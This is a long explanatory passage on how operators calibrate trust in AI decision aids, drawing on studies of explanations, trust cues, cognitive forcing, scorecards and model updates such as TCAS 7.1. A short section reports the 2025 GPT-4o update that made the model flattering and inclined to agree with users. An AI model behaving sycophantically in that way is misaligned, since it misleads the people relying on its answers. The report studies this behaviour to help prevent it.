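An explanation improves reliance if it helps people spot wrong answers, but it may simply make every answer more convincing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after the prediction and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, while their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76 per cent, so they would probably have done much better by always following it.

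*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, found that people who read a language model's ordinary explanations generally overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

A language model can justify a wrong answer about as fluently as a right one, so a convincing explanation may be only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and operators find the explanation convincing for 90 per cent of the right answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. Convincing explanations would then accompany 72 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so a convincing explanation would raise the probability that an answer is right from 80 to only 81 per cent. If operators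 found just 30 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation would raise the probability to 92 per cent. An unconvincing one would lower it to 36 per cent, which would be a good reason to check the answer.

Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither how confident people were nor how much they felt they relied on the AI. People were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, whether or not they saw an explanation.

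### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A better kind of explanation points to something the operator can check. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents manage a simulated sector, while a display showed which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. One agent had taken account of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious. They could assess the agent because the display showed a specific judgement within their expertise. The researchers collected comments in early evaluation sessions, which don't show that controllers would make better decisions with the display.

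In the quiz experiment described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent.

Such an explanation can make a check quick enough to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of an assistant that is rarely wrong, a check was worth making only if it took less than a minute. A dispatcher could replay the five seconds that triggered an alert in that time, but not the whole call. The excerpt would have to reflect what actually influenced the model, or the dispatcher might check the wrong thing.

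Explanations can be too detailed. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay, step by step, how an agent detected a conflict between aircraft, chose a strategy and changed its plan. The developers intend it for training and for reviewing past scenarios, because so much detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine operations. Reserving the display for these uses seems sensible for a fixed assistant, since what controllers learn in training about how it behaves remains useful until the next version.

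### Warnings triggered by the operator's choices

Another approach is to warn operators only when they seem to trust the assistant too much. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied an aviation display that continually showed a system's updated confidence in its own performance. Okamura and Yamada, in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), credit such displays with improving trust and performance. But they argue that someone who already relies on a system too much may not notice the evidence against it, and so needs a prompt.

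They tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes in a road. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the picture themselves. Let Pₐ be the probability that the drone is right and Pₘ the probability that the person is right. The program detected over-trust as follows:

1. It recorded the person's choice. If they chose automatic inspection, it inferred that they believed the drone was better at the task than they were.
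2. It compared Pₐ with Pₘ to see which was really better.
3. If the person chose automatic inspection when Pₘ was greater than Pₐ, it flagged that checkpoint.
4. If it had also flagged at least one of the previous two checkpoints, it showed a cue.

The program gave a cue after two poor choices within three checkpoints, but not after only one. Inferring trust from people's choices avoids interrupting them with a questionnaire, but it assumes that they choose whichever inspector they think is more accurate.

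For the first six checkpoints the weather was good and the drone was right 90 per cent of the time. Then a storm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 per cent. People inspecting the pictures themselves were right about 86 per cent of the time during the storm. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. The table gives the results for the 116 people who completed at least 15 checkpoints. The storm figures cover the last six of those checkpoints.

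| Cue | Chose manual, good weather | Chose manual, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," worked best. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped by pointing to what the person could do differently. People who saw the message also distinguished potholes from intact road significantly better than those with no cue, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. Even with the message, people's accuracy was well below the 86 per cent they could have reached by inspecting every picture themselves.

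People may have treated the message as a second piece of advice and followed it without rethinking how far to trust the drone. In that case, a correct message would still help, but a wrong one could mislead them. The experimenters controlled the drone's reliability and designed the pictures so that people would do better than the drone in the storm. A control room would have to estimate how likely the assistant and the operator are each to be right, and a poor estimate would produce false warnings that operators learn to ignore.

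The rule would also wrongly cue the signaller who left ARS running because he was too busy to do without it, and he would learn nothing new from the cue. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying Pₘ by a factor γ, which is less than 1 when the person has reasons to avoid the manual task. If a signaller would be right 90 per cent of the time and ARS 80 per cent, a γ of 0.8 lowers the signaller's figure to 72 per cent and stops the cue. Somebody would still have to set γ and change it as the workload changed. The experiment tested only over-trust, although the same method could in principle detect operators who reject a tool that is better than they are.

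### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they act on advice. In its most common form, the operator has to record a judgement before seeing the assistant's answer. Other versions delay the answer or show it only on request. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most.

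Ashktorab and colleagues then tested the idea on written answers. They asked 34 staff at a large company to answer employees' questions using a reference document and a reply suggested by AI. Half of the replies contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the document did not support. Some participants had to write their own answer first on half of their tasks. Others had to read the document first, or saw highlighting on the passages most similar to the AI's reply.

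Hallucinations lowered the average quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34, and none of the three methods significantly reduced that loss. Participants used only 13 per cent of the hallucinated replies, compared with 92 per cent of the sound ones, so there was little over-reliance to reduce. The replies came from versions of Flan-T5-XXL, a much older model than current assistants, and the errors current assistants make may be harder to spot.

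The study also found a kind of over-reliance that would not show up in a simple choice between two answers. Some people who had a correct answer added the AI's wrong one to it, even where the two conflicted. A dispatcher could make the same mistake by writing the right floor in an incident log and then pasting in an AI summary that gives a different floor. Requiring the dispatcher to write first would not prevent this, but software that flagged the conflict might.

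Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. Fifteen extra seconds on each of 100 calls would add 25 minutes to a shift. The Swedish dispatchers sent ambulances about twice as fast with the tool's advice, and having to decide alone first could erase much of that gain. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest requiring this step only when the AI's confidence is not high. That would save time, but it requires accurate confidence scores. If the assistant is overconfident on hard cases, operators will not be asked to decide first when they most need to.

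Committing to an answer can also make people defend it, as with the quiz players. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 per cent. Holding to a confident answer is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

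With a conversational assistant, the operator should record the judgement where the assistant cannot read it and simply repeat it back.

### The assistant's wording and manner

Well-organised text can look trustworthy even when its content is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were good.

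Participants trusted most of the plans, whether good or flawed. For the three tasks with good plans, 75 to 97 per cent of participants in each group judged correctly whether to trust the plan. For the three with flawed plans, only 3 to 27 per cent did. The average across all six tasks was about 50 per cent, the score someone would get by trusting every original plan. Editing plans or supervising actions did not make these judgements more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them seem sound.

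Involving people in the agent's work sometimes improved the outcome. In one task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the instructions. People who supervised its actions got the right result 22 or 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for those who did not. But people who could edit plans made the good ones slightly worse on average, and taking part required more effort. Developers may therefore do better to ask for human input at risky steps than throughout the task.

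Research with pilots suggests that an assistant should describe a problem instead of just giving orders. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had a status display with information about the icing, another had a command display that showed how to respond, and a third had neither. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no display, especially with the command display. A pilot can check a description of the icing against other signs, but a command leaves out the reasoning that might reveal the mistake. Each group had only nine pilots.

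Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not certain, but", have the same weakness as inaccurate confidence scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. If an assistant hedges every answer, the hedges don't help operators decide which ones to check. A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers and names the source of the doubt. For example, a dispatcher who reads "The street name was unclear" knows what to ask the caller.

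People may also judge an assistant's manner as they would a colleague's. Li and colleagues suggest that participants saw the overconfident AI as arrogant and the underconfident one as unskilled, which would explain why they lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores. This is a reason to keep an assistant's tone plain, in addition to the FAA's broader objection to personification.

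A fixed assistant that responds to a correction by promising to be more careful cannot keep that promise, but the dispatcher may check its next answer less closely. It would be more accurate, though less polite, for the assistant to say that the error may recur until the developer releases a new version and to tell the dispatcher how to report it.

### Documents for operators

Some information about an assistant is better given before a shift than during a call. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page scorecard for this purpose. An expert rates a system for a particular task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). The system must meet all of a level's requirements to reach that level.

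The researchers, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, give two examples. In one, ChatGPT with GPT-4 answers questions about nuclear science. In the other, a model called PhaseNet picks out earthquake waves in sensor recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | What the expert considers | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well developers have measured performance on the task | 2 | 3 |
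| Bias and robustness | Whether they have measured systematic errors and the effect of changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | How well users can understand and predict the system | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | How well the interface, training and documentation suit users | 3 | 1 |

The levels describe how much developers know and have done about a system, not how well it performs. If thorough tests showed that a dispatch assistant was wrong 40 per cent of the time, it could still reach level 4 for performance characterisation. A dispatcher who took the 4 as a mark of quality would trust the assistant far too much. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the scorecard with performance figures.

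The scorecard is probably more useful to an employer choosing a tool than to someone using it. A low robustness rating could prompt the employer to ask how the assistant performs during a flood, when calls differ from those in the tests. The one-line descriptions of weaknesses discussed earlier would be of more practical help to a dispatcher. The ratings apply to only one task and one version of the assistant, so an expert would have to review them after an update.

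Steinmetz and colleagues say that the model has been very useful in discussions about trustworthiness, but they report no test of whether it changes users' trust or reliance. Their requirements for level 4 in performance include measuring how well people do their work with the system. A similar test of the scorecard would compare operators who had read it with operators who had seen only the performance figures, and measure how often each group followed correct and incorrect advice.

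## Whether feedback to developers and new versions repair trust or disturb it

Suppose a dispatcher reports that an assistant sets the priority too low when the caller is speaking for someone else. Engineers may find the cause within a week, but the assistant will repeat the error on every shift until they release a new version. In the meantime, the dispatcher cannot tell whether engineers are working on the report or nobody has read it.

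That can damage trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reviews earlier research on human teams, in which people trusted decisions more when they felt that others had considered their views, and less when others had ignored them. A developer could limit the damage by telling dispatchers what happened to each report, even when it plans no fix. But that research concerned trust in people, and experiments with machines have had mixed results.

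### Believing that a machine learns from its mistakes

One explanation for why people abandon software after seeing it make a mistake is that they think it cannot learn from the mistake. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 people who imagined managing a call centre and had to forecast the number of calls on a given day. Participants made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and then revised their own. The researchers calculated how much weight they gave the advice:

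weight = (revised estimate − first estimate)/(adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and settles on 5,600 gives the advice a weight of 60 per cent.

Some participants had already watched the adviser in eight practice rounds. One version's error rate stayed at around 5 or 6 per cent for most of the practice, while another's fell from 12 to 4.5 per cent. Both versions were equally accurate in the last practice round, but the improving one had been slightly less accurate on average.

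| Adviser | Not seen in practice | Seen, not improving | Seen, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

Software that made errors without improving lost much of its influence. Visible improvement restored most of that influence, but did not necessarily make people's reliance more appropriate. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5 per cent on average, the same as the steady software's. When two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is about 50 per cent. By that standard, people gave the steady software slightly too little weight and the improving software too much.

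People may trust an algorithm more when told that it has improved, even if they haven't seen the improvement themselves. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told some participants that an algorithm for judging personality was right 80 per cent of the time. Others read that its accuracy had risen from 60 to 70 to 80 per cent over a year, and they trusted it more (5.00 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale). Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found a similar pattern in experiments with 905 people, whose preference for humans over AI shrank when both showed improvement.

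A machine's name alone can affect whether people choose to rely on it. In another study by Reich and colleagues, 200 people chose whether to estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a machine. When the machine was called an "algorithm", 43.6 per cent chose it, compared with 66.7 per cent when it was called a "machine learning algorithm".

The second name is accurate for many fixed assistants, because developers trained them with machine learning. But a dispatcher could easily take it to mean that the assistant learns from corrections during a shift. The study does not show that participants understood the name this way, since the name may also have suggested newer or more capable software. Participants also had only a ten-cent bonus at stake.

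### When the belief is false

Honeycutt and colleagues tested what happens when people wrongly believe that a system is learning from them. They had 107 people review 90 images in which a simulated system had marked human faces. The researchers told some participants that the system would update itself from their feedback after each round of 30 images, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. But the system was right on 80 per cent of the images in every round.

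The false belief had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of the system's accuracy. Estimates fell between the first and third rounds whatever people had been told. Participants who corrected the marks by hand were more likely to think the system had got worse than those who only said whether each result was right. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember.

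This seems to conflict with Reich and colleagues' results, but their participants knew the machine only from a description, whereas these participants had seen it make obvious mistakes. Those who had heard about the updates also believed only weakly that the system used their feedback correctly, rating their agreement at 4.71 out of 7 on average. A firmer belief might have had more effect.

In two further experiments, where errors were less obvious, participants reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages by subject and highlighted the words behind each choice. They thought it became more accurate over time, although its accuracy did not change.

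A dispatcher who makes the same mistake about a reported fault may stop checking for it. Learning the right answers would correct the mistake, but dispatchers often do not learn them. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they were shown the right answers. Otherwise, an assistant that had given only wrong answers persuaded them as well as one that had made no mistakes.

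Developers should avoid telling operators that a fixed assistant "learns from your feedback". It would be more accurate to say that engineers use operators' reports to prepare the next version. Developers could also list the faults that each release has corrected. If accuracy has risen between versions, publishing the figures would give operators an honest reason to trust the developer.

### The case for keeping a version fixed

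The FAA argues for fixed versions because test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Data from service can show how urgently a fault needs correcting, but the new version has to go through assurance too.

A system that learns in service may learn something inaccurate, or something true only of unusual cases, and become less safe than when the regulator accepted it. The FAA suggests that such systems might need active monitoring or repeated certification. Showing that a version fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer can run that many trials for each release, but not for a system that changes after every shift.

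Central releases also keep the system consistent across sites. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same details at two hospitals and gets different diagnoses, because each hospital has updated its copy of the system with local data. If dispatch centres updated their copies this way, an operator who moved between them would have to learn where each copy fails, and reports from one centre would be less useful for judging the copies at others.

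The FAA wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the revision, so that a small correction needs less work than a new system. It does not argue that updates should be as rare as possible.

### The case for faster updates

The longer a version stays in use, the more its surroundings can change. Hatherley uses the term "dataset shift" for a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information arrives in a different format. Its patients may change as wealthier people move into the area. News of a celebrity's illness may bring in many more people worried that they have it.

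The longer operators wait for a new version, the more errors accumulate. Suppose a change in callers' behaviour adds two wrong priorities per 1,000 calls, and a centre handles 500 calls a day, so there is one extra error a day. If the change happens just after a release, about 365 extra errors will accumulate before the next annual release, compared with about 30 if releases are monthly. But with monthly releases, the developer also has twelve chances a year to introduce new errors, and operators have twelve versions to learn.

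Hatherley distinguishes three ways of updating. Under conventional updating, developers do little monitoring and make occasional changes when someone finds a problem. Under dynamic updating, they monitor performance all the time but still release separate versions. Under continuous updating, new data constantly feed back into the model.

Dynamic updating suits a fixed assistant in safety operations because developers can detect a problem quickly without releasing an untested correction. Until the next version is ready, they can warn operators or switch the assistant off for the affected calls. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that regular updates also require developers to test continuously.

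### Rules for planned changes

Regulators have tried to speed up updates without giving up assurance. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance also recommends telling users that updates may alter how the device performs.

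The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A developer must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the developer set them out in advance and documented them.

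The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device, whereas under the AI Act the developer of a tool that sets dispatch priorities generally checks the plan in its own conformity assessment.

Neither approach explicitly requires a developer to report how many cases the old version got right but the new one gets wrong. A plan could set a minimum accuracy of 90 per cent, and an update could meet it while making new errors on calls that dispatchers have learned to leave to the assistant.

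### How pilots' responses led to TCAS 7.1

The collision-avoidance system TCAS II shows how feedback from use can lead to a better version. Like ARS, it changes only when engineers release new software, though it is not a trained model. When two aircraft get too close, it gives pilots a spoken instruction, called a resolution advisory, about how fast to climb or descend.

Version 7.0 of TCAS came into use in Europe in 2000. Its advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required pilots to climb or descend more slowly. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, reports that analysts examining recorded and reported events found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead and made the conflict worse. The advisory was the only one whose words did not make the required manoeuvre clear, and it accounted for up to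 two thirds of all advisories.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, explains that the new version replaced the message to deal with these unintentional errors. The new message, "Level off, level off", always means that pilots should stop climbing or descending.

Analysts also found that version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when one pilot did not follow them and the two aircraft kept converging. IFALPA connects this fault with an accident near Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding correctly and, if one is not, can reverse the instruction to the other.

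Engineers tested the changes before the release. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded flights. The engineers wanted to find out whether the new reversal logic helped when a pilot ignored an advisory. They also wanted to check that it did no harm when both pilots obeyed, a case the old version might already have handled well.

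The European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision. FlightGlobal reports that an analysis for EUROCONTROL found eight other cases of the reversal fault in Europe over five years. In each, the aircraft came dangerously close and "collision was only avoided by chance".

Most of what pilots had learned still applied in the new version. They still had to follow every advisory, and they responded to reversals as before. The new message was the only difference they could see, but it led to a new mistake. According to the ACAS II Bulletin *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014), some climbing pilots responded to it by descending, and some descending pilots by climbing, which could bring them into conflict with a third aircraft.

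This time EUROCONTROL responded with training. It produced an animation of the correct response and advised airlines to update their simulators and include the message in regular training. The bulletin does not give the number of overreactions, so it does not show whether pilots made fewer mistakes with the new message than with the old one.

### Updates that break what operators have learned

Engineers can replace one TCAS message without changing the others, but retraining a model can unexpectedly change its answers on any kind of case. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The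 doctor may now make worse decisions about elderly patients, for whom she trusts the system most.

They tested this with the Marvin game described earlier. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, the new version made no new errors, and these players' scores improved. If Marvin had previously failed on all blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small ones. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Those players did worse than people whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to relearn the error boundary. Their performance stabilised later.

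An update is compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. To measure how close an update comes to this, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right/cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means no new errors. The example below compares two possible updates to a tool that suggests train routes, both tested on the same 100 cases. As in the earlier routing example, accepting a right suggestion saves one minute and accepting a wrong one loses four. The signaller knows exactly which 80 cases the old version gets right, accepts its suggestions on those and works unaided on the other 20.

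| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the old version's 80 right cases | 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Right on the old version's 20 wrong cases | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Total right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | – | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Minutes saved if the signaller keeps old habits | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Both updates are right on 85 cases, but update B loses far more time at first. The signaller initially accepts 12 wrong suggestions, so the tool saves 68 − 48 = 20 minutes instead of 80. If the signaller learned exactly where update B fails, the tool would save 85 minutes per 100 cases, 5 more than before the update. If the signaller kept the old habits for 100 cases and then mastered the new version at once, making up the 60 lost minutes would take another 1,200 cases, compared with 400 for update A.

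For an operator like this one, the compatibility score is also the probability that advice they have learned to accept is still right, so it can replace p in the earlier rule for accepting advice. The threshold here is 80 per cent, so an update that scored below 0.8 would make the operator's old habits harmful. Even update A would barely meet the 95 per cent threshold for the emergency calls in the earlier example.

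### Training a more compatible version

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining often produces low compatibility scores. They trained two types of model for each of three tasks, predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The scores ranged from 0.40, for one of the hospital-death models, to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the retrained model kept only 40 per cent of its predecessor's right answers.

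That model had improved by another measure, with the probability that it would rank a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rising from 0.68 to 0.77. But better ranking does not guarantee more right answers. The score of 0.40 means the new version kept 40 per cent of the old one's right answers. Even if it corrected every old error, it could match the old version's accuracy only if that version had been right no more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also an unusually large change, so updates to a mature product may keep more of its right answers.

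The cause is the way developers train models. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The usual loss takes no account of what the previous version did, so a new error counts the same as an old one. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual loss, D equals L on cases that the old version got right and 0 on all others, and λ sets the weight given to new errors. With λ = 3, the penalty for failing on a case that the old version got right is four times the penalty for an equally bad failure on a case that it got wrong.

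Another method tested was to train the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. Doing this on every case makes the new model more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes, so another version does it only where the old model was right.

In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could make the model noticeably worse. Compatibility should therefore not always take priority. For example, a dispatch service might accept some new errors on minor injuries if the new version detects many more cardiac arrests. The compatibility score counts every case equally, so a developer should also report it separately for the most dangerous kinds of call.

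### New versions of language models

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which can lower the compatibility score even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. If a developer tests it twice and treats the second test as a new version, the compatibility score will be about 0.9. To separate the effect of an update from chance, developers can ask each version the same questions many times, and compare the new version's score with the score that the old version gets against itself.

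Many questions also have no single right answer, and an update can change how a model responds without making it fail more tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more flattering and more inclined to agree with users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanation shows how user feedback can make a new version worse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and user trials. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

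A dispatch service could make the same mistake by treating approval ratings as evidence of accuracy. Dispatchers may well approve of an assistant that agrees with them about a call's priority. A report of what the ambulance crew found would be far more useful for training the next version.

A new version could also improve overall while getting worse in a way that operators would find hard to notice. Suppose the old version usually warned a dispatcher when it could not open a patient's record. After a year, the dispatcher may reasonably assume that no warning means the assistant has read the record. If the new version omits this warning more often, that assumption becomes dangerous, even though the assistant's other answers are as good as before.

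Without retraining, the developer might be able to reduce such omissions by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. But the correction would apply only to products that include those instructions, so two tools built on the same model may differ in how often they leave out a problem.

### Telling operators what has changed

Operators may not notice that an update has made their assistant worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept their trust after an update reduced performance. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. These findings suggest that a notice that reads only "The assistant has been updated" could raise trust whether or not the new version deserves it. Hatherley also warns that users may assume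 the latest version is the best one.

After an update, even experts may also be unable to explain why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity". Ordinary explanations cover only the current answer. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare the two versions, but warns that they would be approximations and might make users too confident.

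He also proposes "update cards" to inform users of changes in a system's performance, training data, limitations and error boundary. These would be impractical for a system that changed every other day, and too much detail could overload people. A card for dispatchers should therefore be short. It might list the new version as better with callers who speak for someone else, worse with callers on speakerphone, and otherwise unchanged. A dispatcher could use that during a call, unlike a statement that overall accuracy has risen from 91 to 93 per cent.

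IFALPA advised airlines to tell crews about the new version of TCAS and train them on the new message before introducing it. It also told pilots to check before each flight which version was installed, because some aircraft would still have the old software while others had the new. Control room operators should be able to find the version number just as easily, especially if different desks receive an update on different days.

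Training could focus on the cases where the two versions disagree. In the routing example, update A changes whether the suggestion is right in 13 of the 100 cases, and update B in 29. Practising on these would teach a signaller more than practising on cases that both versions get right. The set should include the new errors as well as the corrected ones, or signallers would see only the improvements.

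Experienced operators may find it hard to change their habits. Biswas and colleagues suggested that repeated use may make expectations more stable, which could explain why people often did not change their estimates of an AI's accuracy after seeing a result. A veteran may need more practice with a new version than someone who has never used the old one.

### How much old experience still counts

An operator does not have to start again with each version. If the developer has tested both versions on the same cases, it can estimate the new accuracy for a particular kind of call from the old accuracy, a:

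new accuracy = C × a + F × (1 − a)

C is the compatibility score for that kind of call, and F is the share of the old version's errors that the new one corrects. Suppose a dispatcher knows that the old version was right on 95 per cent of calls about falls. If C is 0.96 and F is 0.5, the new version should be right on about 94 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.937).

The dispatcher's overall estimate therefore needs little change, but knowing where the old version's errors occurred is now much less useful. In 1,000 of these calls, the new version would make about 63 errors, 38 of them on calls that the old version got right. A dispatcher who checked only where the old version went wrong would miss about 60 per cent of the errors.

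Experience with the old version is an even weaker guide to the new version's rare failures. A dispatcher may have seen the old version handle 3,000 calls without a serious error. If the developer tests the new version on 300 similar calls and finds no serious errors, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about one call in 100. The old record makes a much lower rate plausible, but only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The developer could check this by running both versions on live calls, without showing dispatchers the new version's answers, and examining every case where the two disagree.
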